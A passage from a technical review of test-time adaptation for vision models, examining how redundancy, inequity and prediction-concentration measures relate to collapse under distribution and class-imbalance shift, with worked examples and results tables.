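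The main correction resembles re-estimating batch normalisation statistics. For each token position and feature dimension, it shifts and rescales the value x so that corrupted images have the same mean and standard deviation as clean ones:

T(x) = μₛ + (σₛ/σₜ)(x − μₜ)

The subscript s refers to clean images and t to the incoming corrupted ones. Piórczyński and colleagues applied this at several layers of the vision encoders of three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They tested it on RealWorldQA, a set of 765 multiple-choice questions about photographs, under 15 corruptions at severity 5.

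| Model | Accuracy lost to corruption (points) | Change with plain correction (points) | Change with weighted correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 8.1 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 12.3 | −1.7 | +1.1 |
| Ovis2-4B | 10.4 | +1.6 | +1.6 |

The weighted version corrects some layers more strongly than others and recovered 9% to 15% of the lost accuracy. Piórczyński and colleagues tested whether the correction was too crude by training a small neural network on matched pairs of clean and corrupted tokens, which a deployed system would not have. At its best layer, the network recovered at most a quarter of the lost accuracy on new images.

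In Qwen2.5-VL-3B under Gaussian noise, replacing every token at a single layer with its true clean value restored accuracy to its level on clean images. Recovering half of the lost accuracy required replacing about a third of the image patches, or 60% of the feature dimensions, so the damage was not confined to a small part of the representation.

The likely reason is that corruption moves each token in its own direction. Suppose it moves one token by (1, 3) and another by (1, −3). They share only the shift (1, 0), and removing it eliminates 2 of the 20 units of squared shift. But if a classifier uses the average of the two tokens, the vertical shifts cancel and the same correction removes the whole shift. In the real models, Piórczyński and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise five types of scene from averaged tokens. Corruption lowered its accuracy from 94.5% to 57.6%, and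 matching the mean and standard deviation of the averages raised it to 84.0%. Applying the same form of correction to every token at the same point in the network recovered essentially none of the language models' lost accuracy.

Piórczyński and colleagues conclude that a correction applied at one place in the encoder can do only so much if it is the same for every image and token position. Their calculation bounds only how much of the shift such a correction can remove, and the limit on accuracy comes from experiments on one small benchmark. Their conclusion does not cover corrections that use the rest of the image, or updates to the weights. Entropy minimisation also looks unpromising, because confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones under Gaussian noise. A correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in about 59% of pairs, where chance would give 50%.

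### Where collapse to one class is possible

Collapse can build up over a stream only if the method keeps its updates, and it is most likely when giving every image the same label also satisfies the objective. A teacher and student that both label everything "bus" with full confidence agree perfectly, so a teacher that is updated along with the student does not prevent collapse. If the teacher is frozen and still predicts several classes, a student that predicts only one has a higher loss. In test-time training, the rotation or reconstruction task would fail if all images had identical features, but the features can still vary in ways that do not affect the main head's predictions.

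| Family | What it updates | Can it collapse to one class? |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Shared encoder | Yes, as a side effect that the auxiliary loss does not reward |
| Agreement across copies | Network weights or text prompt | Not over a stream if it resets after each image |
| Teacher and student | Student, and usually the teacher | Yes, though a frozen teacher opposes it |
| T3A | Class vectors | Yes, if one vector comes to win for most images, but the features stay intact |
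| LAME | Output probabilities | Only within a batch, because nothing carries over |

Sójka and colleagues tested CoTTA at 50 times its default learning rate. With its usual moving teacher, accuracy was 10.1% on repeated CIFAR-10-C and 0.1% on repeated ImageNet-C, about what a network would get by giving every image the same label or by guessing at random. With a frozen teacher, accuracy was 41.4% and 17.3%, still below the source model's on both benchmarks.

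## Redundancy in learned features as a predictor of failure

A network with 2,048 features per image can tell many classes apart only if those features vary in different ways. If they all rise and fall together, they are redundant and hold no more information than a single feature. Some of the failing teacher–student runs lost much of their feature diversity, and redundancy also jumped when Tent collapsed on noisy images. Several groups have therefore proposed redundancy as a warning sign. To predict failure, it would have to change before accuracy falls and differ between shifts where adaptation helps and shifts where it does harm.

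### Measuring redundancy

Niu and colleagues compute redundancy from a batch of B images with D features each. For every pair of features i and j, they subtract each feature's batch mean and calculate the correlation C(i, j). Redundancy is then

R = Σ C(i, j)² / (D − 1)

where the sum runs over all i ≠ j, so each pair counts twice. Take three features, with a correlation of 0.9 between two of them and no other correlations. Then R = 2 × 0.81 / 2 = 0.81. If all three pairs have a correlation of 0.9, R = 6 × 0.81 / 2 = 2.43. The maximum is D, when every pair has a correlation of 1 or −1.

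Other papers measure redundancy differently. *Decoupling Stability and Plasticity for Multi-Modal Test-Time Adaptation* (He, Guo and Jin, 2026) divides the same sum by D(D − 1), so the maximum is 1. *FRET* (You, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds up absolute values instead of squares and does not divide the total. Sójka and colleagues track effective rank, which falls as redundancy rises. The singular values of the feature matrix measure how much the features vary along each independent direction. The usual definition of effective rank converts them into shares s that sum to one and takes exp(−Σ s log s). Three equal shares give an effective rank of 3, and a single dominant share gives a value close to 1.

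The table applies all four measures to the example, for features with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Three features | R | Divided by D(D − 1) | Sum of absolute values | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 |
| One pair at 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 1.8 | 2.62 |
| All pairs at 0.9 | 2.43 | 0.81 | 5.4 | 2.18 |

Values from different papers are therefore not comparable. With 2,048 features, a score of 0.5 is close to the minimum on Niu and colleagues' scale but halfway up He and colleagues' scale.

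The formula in *FRET* also doesn't subtract each feature's mean. If two independent features each have a mean equal to their standard deviation, their entry in the matrix is 0.5 instead of 0. Each pair counts twice, so they add 1 to the score. With 512 such features, the score would be about 131,000, half of its maximum, without any correlation. The final features of a standard ResNet are never negative, so their means are usually well above zero. A shift that raises these means relative to their standard deviations would increase the score and could look like growing redundancy.

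R has a different weakness because it depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 9 and 1, so R is 0. Rotating the features of all images by 45 degrees gives a correlation of 0.8 and an R of 1.28. The rotation preserves the distances between images, and a classifier head rotated in the same way would make the same predictions. Effective rank does not change under rotation.

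### Batch size and class mix

Independent features still show chance correlations in a small batch. If they follow a normal distribution, the expected squared correlation of a pair is 1/(B − 1). There are D(D − 1) ordered pairs, so the expected value of R is

D(D − 1) / (D − 1) × 1/(B − 1) = D/(B − 1)

For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and a batch of 64 images, the expected R of independent features is 2,048/63, or about 32.5. The table gives the expected R for other batch sizes and for ViT-Base, which has 768 features.

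| Images | R, 2,048 features | R, 768 features | Either network, divided by D(D − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 136.5 | 51.2 | 0.067 |
| 64 | 32.5 | 12.2 | 0.016 |
| 256 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 0.004 |
| 50,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |

Batch size also sets a strict lower limit on R. Once the mean is subtracted, the features of 64 images span at most 63 directions, so 2,048 features cannot all be uncorrelated, and R cannot fall below 31.5. An R of 33 is therefore close to the minimum for 64 images, but the same value from 50,000 images would indicate real redundancy. Every correlation is 1 or −1 in a batch of two images and undefined in a batch of one.

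He and colleagues used video clips with corrupted sound to test how batch size affects their score. The score varied more in small batches, but it was always higher for the corrupted sound than for the original. They suggest keeping recent samples in memory to get a larger effective batch. This works for a fixed model, but if the model adapts, features stored from earlier versions may no longer match its current features.

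The class mix also affects R. Take two channels like the one in the earlier example of buses and cars. Each averages 2.8 for buses and 1.2 for cars, and within each class the two vary independently, each with a variance of 0.36.

| Batch | Correlation | R |
|---|---|---|
| Half buses, half cars | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 90% buses, 10% cars | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Only buses | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The channels are correlated because both distinguish buses from cars, and the correlation disappears when only one class is left. The network is the same in all three rows. Imbalance can also raise R. If a network trained on 1,000 classes receives images of only two, most of the variation in its features may lie along the line between those two classes. On a class-blocked stream, R could therefore rise or fall sharply even if the network doesn't change.

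### Redundancy and the severity of a shift

You et al. found that the redundancy score of a ResNet-18's 512 features rose with the level of corruption on CIFAR-10-C. Niu et al. found the same trend on ImageNet-C before any adaptation, as a later section describes. He et al. found it in a model that classifies video clips from picture and sound, as they added more Gaussian noise.

He and colleagues also offer a proof that shift raises redundancy. They write the features of a shifted input as

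z̃ = z + αv

where z is the vector of original features, v is a fixed direction, and α is how far the shift moves this particular input. The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The original features have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlations.
2. α is independent of z, with a mean of 0 and a variance σ² greater than 0.
3. The direction v affects at least two features.

The covariance between features i and j is then σ²v(i)v(j), and their correlation is

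C(i, j) = σ²v(i)v(j) / √((1 + σ²v(i)²)(1 + σ²v(j)²))

This is non-zero for any two features that v affects, so R is greater than 0. If v is 1 for both features, the correlation is 0.5 when σ² = 1, 0.8 when σ² = 4, and 0.9 when σ² = 9. He and colleagues interpret σ² as the severity of the shift.

The proof depends mostly on its first assumption, which sets R to its minimum of 0 at the start, so any correlation counts as an increase. If the features start with a correlation of 0.8 and noise adds an independent value with a variance of 1 to each, the correlation falls to 0.4. If fog moves the features of every image by the same amount, σ² is 0 and R stays the same, however far the features move. The proof therefore describes one way a shift can raise redundancy, and the evidence that real corruptions usually do so comes from the measurements.

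These measurements also don't show whether adaptation will fail. Accuracy and many other measures of a network's condition fall as corruption gets more severe. Redundancy could track severity closely and still not improve a prediction of collapse based on severity alone.

### Finding the corrupted input

He and colleagues use redundancy to decide which part of a model to adapt. Their models have separate encoders for picture and sound, followed by a module that projects both into a shared feature space. If a microphone picks up traffic noise while the picture stays clear, adapting both encoders could damage the picture encoder, which was working well.

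Entropy does not reliably show whether the sound or the picture in a video clip is corrupted. In VGGSound-C, a set of clips in which the sound is usually more informative than the picture, predictions from the sound have lower entropy even when the sound is corrupted. He and colleagues compare the redundancy of the sound and picture features, and treat the input with the higher score as shifted if it exceeds the other by at least 0.05. Both scores come from the same clips, so the batch size and class mix are identical, which avoids much of the problem with absolute values.

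Their method, DASP, trains a large added module for the input it identifies as shifted. For the other input, it trains only a small module and penalises departures from the source model's predictions. They tested DASP and a version that swaps the two treatments on Kinetics50-C, a set of clips of 50 human actions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for continual adaptation.

| Version | Corrupted picture | Corrupted sound | Corruption alternates |
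|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 59.9 | 69.3 | 62.6 |
| DASP | 65.3 | 72.5 | 67.3 |
| Treatments swapped | 52.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 |

When the picture was corrupted, swapping the treatments lowered performance by 13 points and left the model worse than with no adaptation. This intervention is evidence that the redundancy score contains useful information. But the score identifies where a shift is, which is different from predicting whether adapting to it will work.

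In He and colleagues' experiments, corruption raised the redundancy of the affected input on both datasets. When the sound was corrupted and the model was reset between corruptions, Tent reduced average accuracy on VGGSound-C from 25.6% to 4.5%, but barely changed it on Kinetics50-C, from 69.3% to 69.6%. A rise in redundancy alone therefore did not predict whether Tent would fail. The size of the rise might still do so, but the source models also differ greatly in accuracy, which could explain the different outcomes instead.

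### Redundancy during a collapse

Niu and colleagues also computed R on each test batch in the Tent runs on Gaussian noise described earlier. Those runs worked at severity 3 and collapsed at severity 5. ViT-Base had the same two outcomes on shot noise.

| Network and corruption | Severity 3 | Severity 5, while accuracy improves | Severity 5, at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation, Gaussian noise | Stable | Level | Sharp rise |
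| ViT-Base, shot noise | Steady fall | Fall | Sharp rise |

In the runs reported by Niu and colleagues, redundancy rose only as the model collapsed. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that changes in redundancy predict collapse. Until then, redundancy followed much the same course in the failing runs as in the successful ones, staying level in the ResNet and falling in the transformer, so an operator who watched only the direction of change would have had no reason to stop. Inequity, the measure of class bias examined in the next section, began to rise earlier.

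A late signal can still be useful, because an operator can then restore the source model. But a collapse also shows up in the predicted labels, which are easier to monitor. They require only one count per class, whereas R for 2,048 features requires about two million correlations.

A further complication with the ResNet trace is that many of the network's features are nearly inactive, because group normalisation can make them negative and the next step replaces negative values with zero. Before adaptation, 75.6% of the features had a mean absolute value below 0.1. After Tent, 87.0% did, and the share below 0.01 had grown from 0.9% to 32.7%. Calculating a correlation means dividing by the standard deviation, which produces extreme values for a feature that hardly varies. Niu and colleagues therefore normalised along the feature dimension for this network instead of across the batch. The resulting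 score is not the sum of squared correlations defined above, so the transformer gives the cleaner evidence. He and colleagues deal with the same problem by leaving out features with almost no variance.

Part of the delay may occur because R subtracts the batch mean, so it does not respond to a change that is the same for every image. Suppose a head labels an image "bus" if its second feature is larger than its first, and "car" otherwise. Four images have the features (0, 1), (0, 2), (3, 1) and (3, 2), so the head labels the first two "bus" and the last two "car". The features are uncorrelated, and R is 0. If adaptation adds 5 to the second feature of every image, the head labels all four "bus", but R is still 0.

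If the last normalisation layer feeds directly into the head, changing a shift β in that layer adds the same amount to a feature for every image, and changing a scale γ to another non-zero value multiplies the feature by a constant. Neither changes any squared correlation, so a real network could in principle collapse through these parameters alone while R remained constant.

R rises when adaptation moves images by different amounts in a shared direction. He and colleagues' formula may describe this situation better than it describes an ordinary corruption. If Tent pushes every image towards the region for "bus", but some further than others, then α is the distance each image moves and σ² grows as the distances spread out. The images could first drift uniformly without changing R, which would then jump once they moved at different speeds. That sequence would match the traces, although Niu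 and colleagues did not measure the movements needed to confirm it.

### Effective rank over long streams

Sójka and colleagues measured the diversity of the student's features in their repeated streams by effective rank. It tended to drop severely in runs where accuracy fell below the source model's, and it stayed high when the teacher was frozen. This extends the link between redundancy and failure beyond Tent to methods that train a student on a teacher's predictions. Effective rank also does not depend on the choice of axes in feature space.

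The comparison does not show that low rank causes failure, because freezing the teacher also changes the labels that the student learns from, and better labels could have preserved both accuracy and rank. High rank does not seem to rule out harm either. With batches of 10, CoTTA and PETAL with a frozen teacher reached 50.3% and 50.7% accuracy on the repeated DomainNet-126 stream, below the source model's 54.7%. PETAL also scored below the source model on CCC, at 13.9% compared with 16.8%. Redundancy may be more closely tied to collapse than to these milder losses, in which a model still uses its features, but less well.

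### Adapting by reducing redundancy

If redundancy causes failure, reducing it should help. You et al. tested two ways of doing this. The simpler method, S-FRET, uses gradient steps to minimise their redundancy score on each batch, without using predictions or pseudo-labels. On PACS and Office-Home, its accuracy was comparable to that of most existing methods when each method was tuned for the highest accuracy.

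S-FRET works much less well when class frequencies change. You et al. tested this on a version of CIFAR-100-C in which some classes are common and many are rare. They attribute the weakness to the redundancy score, which contains no information about classes. The two-channel example suggests how this can do damage. In the balanced batch, the channels have a correlation of 0.64 only because both separate buses from cars. A method that minimises redundancy can lower the score by removing this shared class information from one of the channels. With balanced classes and many features, the loss may be small. When a few common classes dominate the batch, the differences between them account for most of the correlations, so minimising redundancy is more likely to remove those differences.

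The second method, G-FRET, is meant to fix this. It starts from the D × D matrix ZᵀZ, where Z holds the batch's features, and splits it into its diagonal and everything else. The diagonal links each feature only to itself, and the remaining entries link different features. G-FRET multiplies the features by a normalised version of each part, which gives an "attention" representation from the diagonal and a "redundant" one from the rest. The classifier head turns both into predictions. The method then minimises two losses:

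- The first pulls each image's attention representation towards the centre of its predicted class, and away from the other centres and from the image's own redundant representation.
- The second lowers the entropy of the attention predictions and pushes them away from the redundant predictions.

G-FRET outperformed the other methods on PACS and Office-Home with both a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. This is weak evidence about redundancy because the method also does several other things. The normalisation divides each entry by the square roots of its row and column totals. For a diagonal matrix, this turns every non-zero entry into 1, so the attention representation is identical to the original features. The second loss therefore contains ordinary entropy minimisation, the same objective as Tent's, and the first adds pseudo-labels. S-FRET, the version that fails under label shift, is a cleaner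 test of redundancy. Niu and colleagues also minimise R directly, and their results are covered in the later discussion of methods for preventing collapse.

### When redundancy is a sign of good training

Low redundancy is not always desirable, because successful training can itself produce highly redundant features. Late in training, once a classifier makes no more errors on its training data, its features often settle into a regular pattern called neural collapse. Despite the name, this has nothing to do with a model that gives every image the same label. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, list its four properties:

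1. The features of all images in a class converge to the class average.
2. The class averages spread out as evenly as possible around their common centre. Two classes lie in opposite directions, and three form angles of 120 degrees.
3. Each class average points in the same direction as the head's weight vector for that class.
4. The head in effect assigns each image to the nearest class average.

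With K classes, the averages span only K − 1 directions. If a network has two classes and has fully reached this state, all its feature vectors lie at two points. Every pair of features that vary has a correlation of 1 or −1, and R reaches its maximum, D, even though the classifier makes no mistakes. A failing network whose feature vectors all vary along a single line has the same R.

The effect is smaller with more classes. In this state, a ResNet-18 with 512 features and ten balanced classes would have an R of at least 56, whatever the batch size. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the minimum is only about 1. Real networks approach this state without reaching it, and they fall further short on images they did not train on. Even so, the minimum for ten classes shows that reducing R can conflict with good classification, because an R below 56 would require features to vary within each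 class, and the first property of neural collapse removes that variation.

R is therefore hard to interpret without a reference value from the same network on clean data, using the same batch size and a similar class mix. Even if R rises above that value, the features may vary along fewer directions either because noise dominates them or because the features within each class cluster more tightly. These cases differ in how the remaining directions relate to the classifier head, and R is computed without the head.

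Chen and colleagues measure that relationship directly. For an image with features h and a class with weight vector w, they scale both vectors to length 1 and compute

d = ‖h/‖h‖ − w/‖w‖‖

The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction, 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. In the earlier example of T3A, fog moved a car's features to (0.64, 0.77), while the weight vectors were (1, 0) for "car" and (0, 1) for "bus". The features are 0.85 from "car" and 0.68 from "bus", so the head labels the car a bus.

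Chen and colleagues argue that during training each image's features, not just the class average, converge to the weight vector of the image's class. They prove this for the standard supervised loss, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet the distance between features and weight vector fell throughout training for several kinds of network. On ImageNet-C, they found that the features of misclassified images were far from the weight vector of the true class and much closer to that of the predicted class. The gap widened as Gaussian noise or snow became more severe. They conclude that this misalignment is the main reason for the loss of accuracy under shift.

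The gap is almost guaranteed. If all weight vectors have the same length and the head has no constant terms, the predicted class is the one whose weight vector is closest to the image's features. Any misclassified image must then be closer to the wrong class than to the right one, so saying that its features are misaligned largely restates that the prediction is wrong. The widening of the gap with severity is more informative, because it means the mistakes become larger and harder to reverse. A small correction would fix the foggy car, but an image that has moved almost all the way to "bus" needs a large one, and an update based on the model's own prediction would move it in the wrong direction.

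NCTTA tries to reduce this risk by aligning an image's features with several likely classes instead of a single predicted label. It scores every class by a mixture of its probability and its closeness to the features, then pulls the features towards the few highest-scoring classes and away from the rest. It also leaves out images whose predictions have high entropy. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 66.61%, 14.52 points higher than Tent's. NCTTA combines the alignment loss with the entropy filter and entropy minimisation, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of realigning the features.

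An operator might use the distance to the predicted class as a warning, since computing it, unlike the distance to the true class, doesn't require labels. Chen and colleagues found that this distance was larger on average for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. But it is close to a measure of confidence, so it may fail as entropy does when a shift moves many images firmly into the region of one wrong class.

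## Unequal class representation as a predictor of failure

The redundancy score does not use the classifier head, so it cannot show whether a network has begun to favour one class. Two other measures do use it, but without labels, a high share of "bus" predictions could mean either that the street has many buses or that the network favours that class.

### Imbalance in the stream, bias in the model

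Label imbalance is a property of the data, while prediction bias also depends on the model. Data from a bus depot is strongly imbalanced, but a perfect classifier has no prediction bias on it. If a classifier labels half of all cars as buses, it is biased even when all classes are equally common.

Niu and colleagues show that either one can ruin adaptation. The table gives mean accuracy (%) on ImageNet-C at severity 5. Shuffling keeps the classes roughly balanced over time, while sorting by class makes them extremely imbalanced.

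| Network | No adaptation | Tent, shuffled | Tent, sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0 | 42.6 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6 | 25.1 | 22.0 |
| ViT-Base, layer normalisation | 29.9 | 47.9 | 47.3 |

With batch normalisation, imbalance clearly causes the failure, because Tent works well until the images arrive in class order. The group-normalised network fails on the shuffled stream too, and sorting lowers its accuracy by only another three points. On fog, its accuracy is only 3.1% even when the images are shuffled. Its tendency to favour one class therefore develops even when the images are not sorted by class.

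Imbalance can also create bias during adaptation. At the depot, almost every update strengthens the model's tendency to predict "bus". Because all images share the updated parameters, the model is then more likely to label the next car "bus".

A biased model can also unbalance the data it learns from, because many methods update only on confident predictions. Suppose 50 buses and 50 cars pass in fog, and the network is confident about 40 of the buses and 10 of the cars. It then updates on a set that is 80% buses, much as it would at a bus depot.

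### Inequity

Niu and colleagues measure bias by averaging the features of all images in a batch and passing this average through the classifier head as if it came from a single image. If p is the resulting set of class probabilities and C the number of classes, inequity is

I = log C − H(p)

where H is the entropy. If every class is equally represented, the average should lie between all of them, and the head should be as uncertain as possible about it.

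With ten classes, a uniform prediction has an entropy of log 10, or 2.30, so I = 0. If the head gives one class a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, then

H = −0.91 log 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 × log 0.01 = 0.086 + 0.414 = 0.50

and I = 2.30 − 0.50 = 1.80. The maximum is log C, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand, so values for different numbers of classes are not directly comparable.

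Inequity responds to changes that don't affect redundancy. In the earlier example, adding 5 to the second feature of all four images changed every label to "bus" but left the redundancy score at 0. If the two features are the logits for "car" and "bus", the average logits go from 1.5 and 1.5 to 1.5 and 6.5. Inequity rises from 0 to 0.65, close to its maximum of 0.69 for two classes.

In the Tent runs on Gaussian noise described earlier, inequity also signalled failure earlier than redundancy did. At severity 5, where the group-normalised ResNet-50 collapsed, inequity began to grow faster and faster early in adaptation, then rose sharply during the collapse. At severity 3, where adaptation worked, it stayed within a stable range. ViT-Base showed the same contrast on shot noise.

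Four runs are too few to choose an alarm threshold or estimate how often it would give false alarms. The successful and failing runs also differ in severity, which affects much else about the network. Inequity was already higher at severity 5 before the first update, and the next section examines whether that initial bias predicts the outcome.

### Prediction concentration

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, use a measure that they call prediction concentration. They average the logits of all images in a batch, convert the averages into probabilities p̂ with softmax, and compute

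Cₜ = Σ p̂(c) log p̂(c)

This is the negative entropy of p̂. It rises as p̂ becomes more concentrated, from −log C when the average logits are equal for all classes to 0 when p̂ puts all probability on one class.

Although Niu and colleagues start from features and Lim and colleagues from logits, a linear head gives them the same probabilities. Let fᵢ be the features of image i, and let the head compute logits as W fᵢ + b. The logits for the average features are

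W (1/B) Σ fᵢ + b = (1/B) Σ (W fᵢ + b)

which is the average of the logits. So p and p̂ are identical, and I = log C + Cₜ. In the example with ten classes, Cₜ is −0.50 and I is 1.80. Standard ResNets and vision transformers have linear heads, so for these networks the two measures rise and fall together and do not count as independent evidence.

Lim and colleagues compared the concentration of predictions, Cₜ, with accuracy on CCC-Hard, the hardest level of the CCC benchmark. The model adapted using ETA, a version of EATA that filters images but does not penalise weight changes. They report a Pearson correlation of 0.88. By their definition, a high Cₜ signals a risk of collapse, so the correlation should be negative. They probably left out the sign or used entropy in place of Cₜ. Either way, they mean that accuracy falls as predictions become more concentrated.

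This correlation is weaker without the largest logits, but it does not depend on a handful of outliers. When Lim and colleagues recomputed the measure without the largest logit in each batch, the correlation was 0.85, and without the largest 10% it was 0.77.

The correlation is weaker evidence that concentration predicts failure, because it compares concentration with accuracy at the same point in adaptation and so treats concentration as a symptom. Lim and colleagues chose ETA on CCC-Hard because it collapses clearly, and any quantity that differs between a working and a collapsed model would correlate strongly with accuracy there. Testing whether concentration gives early warning would require comparing it at one step with accuracy several hundred steps later.

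### Averaging logits or probabilities

Lim and colleagues kept adaptation stable by using averaged logits to measure bias and decide when to reset the model. When they averaged the predicted probabilities instead, a more obvious measure, accuracy on CCC-Hard was only 0.69%. They argue that confident predictions drive both the updates and the collapse, and that averaging probabilities lets uncertain predictions dilute the confident ones.

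Suppose one image has logits of 8 for "bus" and 0 for "car", and another has 0 for "bus" and 2 for "car". The probabilities of "bus" are 0.9997 and 0.12, which average 0.56. The average logits are 4 and 1, which give "bus" a probability of 0.95. The first image has more influence when the logits are averaged because its logits are further apart.

This also makes the measure sensitive to confidence. In the next table, a network with two classes labels 60% of images "bus" and 40% "car". The gap between the larger and smaller logit is the same for every image within a row, and only this gap changes between rows. The last two columns give log C minus the entropy of each average.

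| Lead of the winning logit | Probability of the predicted class | From average logits (inequity) | From average probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 10 | Above 0.999 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 20 | Above 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

Inequity grows thirtyfold although no label changes. It would stay at 0 if the two labels were equally common, so growing confidence raises inequity only when one label is already more common. Since Tent can inflate logits, part of the early rise in inequity in its failing runs may reflect growing confidence. That could make inequity a better warning of collapse but a worse estimate of how unequally the network currently uses its classes.

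Amplification might also let a few images with very large logits dominate the average. Lim and colleagues tested this by increasing the variation in logit size across images more than fifteenfold. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on CCC-Hard and less than 0.3 points on the easiest level.

These tests compare the two averages by the accuracy of the complete reset method, so they don't directly measure which one detects bias better. The averages also have different typical ranges, so a starting threshold that suits one may be wrong for the other.

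### When most classes never appear

In *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance*, Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues studied streams that contain only some of the training classes. For example, a wildlife camera may photograph the same few species for weeks, although its network was trained to recognize hundreds.

A small network was trained on clean handwritten digits and then adapted to noisy ones. When all ten digits appeared during adaptation, accuracy remained stable. When only the digit 5 appeared, accuracy improved and then declined, and the features of the missing digits moved towards those of the 5. The network and the noise were the same in both runs, so the change in class frequencies caused the difference.

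Weerasinghe and colleagues attribute the bias to β, the learned shift in batch normalisation. In their analysis, entropy minimisation moves β in the direction that raises the logit of the dominant class, even for images of other classes.

Suppose the last normalisation layer feeds directly into a head with weight vectors (1, 0) for "bus" and (0.2, 0.98) for "car". At the depot, 50 updates each move β by 0.1 along the "bus" vector, for a total shift of (5, 0). This raises every image's "bus" logit by 5 and its "car" logit by 1. An image of a car that had logits of 3 for "car" and 0 for "bus" now has 4 and 5, so the network labels it a bus.

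Their proof assumes that every update has the same magnitude and that the layers after β respond in a fixed way. But the entropy gradient approaches zero as predictions become certain, so the proof gives the direction of the drift but not how far it goes. The proof also requires the class vectors to have similar lengths. If the "car" vector were longer than the "bus" vector and pointed almost the same way, a shift toward "bus" could raise the "car" score more than the "bus" score.

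For a larger test, they drew images from 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and repeated them until each corruption had a stream of 150,000 images. At intervals, they measured accuracy on separate images from all 1,000 classes. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over each run and over the 15 corruptions. Peak excess is how far the highest accuracy in a run exceeds that run's average, as a percentage of the average.

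| Method | Accuracy (%) | Peak excess (%) | Accuracy with logit adjustment (%) | Peak excess with logit adjustment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 23.7 | 64.2 | 34.4 | 4.7 |
| EATA | 25.9 | 22.7 | 29.4 | 17.0 |
| DeYO | 22.3 | 43.6 | 30.3 | 16.1 |
| SAR | 32.6 | 9.2 | 34.5 | 5.4 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 48.5 | 29.7 | 4.1 |

The source model's accuracy was 18.0%, the same as in other tests at severity 5, although the paper also labels some of these results severity 3. Tent's average accuracy was higher than the source model's, but Tent lost much of its early gain. On Gaussian noise, for example, its peak accuracy was 69.6% higher than its average of 10.8%, which works out to a peak of 18.3%. On five of the 15 corruptions, including brightness, Tent's average was below the source model's.

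These figures measure whether the model can still recognise classes that are absent from the stream. A bias towards the 100 classes present might even raise accuracy on the stream itself. As with forgetting, the harm appears when the other classes return.

This instability also occurs in models without batch normalisation. ViT-Base, which uses layer normalisation, averaged 57.1% accuracy with Tent, with a peak excess of 95.2%. A peak that far above 57.1% would exceed 100%, so most of the excess must come from a few corruptions with very low average accuracy. More extreme imbalance did not always do more damage. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 3, Tent averaged 62.3% with ten classes in the stream and 62.1% with only one.

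Logit adjustment, the remedy in the table, changes the logits used in the entropy loss:

z′(c) = z(c) + τ log π(c)

Here π(c) is a running estimate of the frequency of class c, based on the predicted labels, and τ sets the strength of the adjustment. If buses make up an estimated 75% of the stream and τ is 1, the loss treats a "bus" probability of 0.95 as 0.98. This halves the push towards "bus", because the entropy gradient shrinks near certainty. But for a car with a "car" probability of 0.70, the adjusted probability of "bus" is 0.56, so the update pushes the prediction towards "bus". The adjustment can therefore slow the drift towards a dominant class and still push examples of a rare class towards the wrong label. It raised the average accuracy of every method in the table, but lowered EATA's accuracy on motion blur, snow and contrast by about 4 to 5 points each.

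### Earlier remedies

Earlier methods also try to keep a skewed stream from biasing the model. NOTE (Gong and colleagues, 2022) keeps a small memory of recent images, with roughly equal numbers from each predicted class, and updates the network on them. It also corrects the stored normalisation statistics separately for each image, but only where the image's own statistics clearly differ from them. RoTTA (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023) combines a similar memory with a teacher network and a student network.

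A memory of this kind balances updates across the predicted classes, which may not match the true ones. Suppose a stream contains 50 buses and 50 cars, and the network labels all the buses and 20 of the cars "bus". A memory with equal numbers of "bus" and "car" predictions would then contain only about 36% buses. The memory is imbalanced even though the stream was balanced, but the equal number of updates for each label may still limit the network's bias.

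In tests by Lim and colleagues, RoTTA coped with correlated classes. On a sequence of ImageNet-C corruptions, its accuracy was 29.1% when the images were shuffled and 29.7% when images of the same class tended to arrive together, compared with 18.0% for the source model. On the easiest level of CCC, however, RoTTA averaged only 2.3%, while the source model averaged 33.9%. RoTTA's moving teacher may be responsible for this low accuracy, so the result does not show that its memory failed.

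ROID (Marsden, Döbler and Yang, 2024) includes a step called prior correction, which adjusts predictions to the class frequencies. In its textbook form, such a correction multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the class's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results to sum to one. Take a vehicle with probabilities of 0.55 for "car" and 0.45 for "bus", and a network trained on equal numbers of each. If 90% of the vehicles are now buses, the probability of "bus" becomes

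0.45 × 1.8 / (0.45 × 1.8 + 0.55 × 0.2) = 0.88

This is the right answer at a depot. But if the 90% figure comes from a biased network on a street where cars and buses are equally common, the correction changes a correct "car" to "bus" and strengthens the bias.

Niu and colleagues switched off ROID's prior correction in their comparison because they found that the correction significantly reduced accuracy. ROID was still stable without it, averaging 39.6% accuracy with the group-normalised ResNet-50 on class-sorted images with no reset between corruptions, where Tent averaged 0.4%. This stability must come from ROID's other parts, one of which blends some of the source model's weights back in as the model adapts.

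### A correct model can look biased

Inequity has the same problem as prior correction. For example, a network might sort images into ten classes, giving its predicted class a logit of 10 and every other class a logit of 0. In the skewed stream below, 55% of the images show buses and each of the other nine classes makes up 5%.

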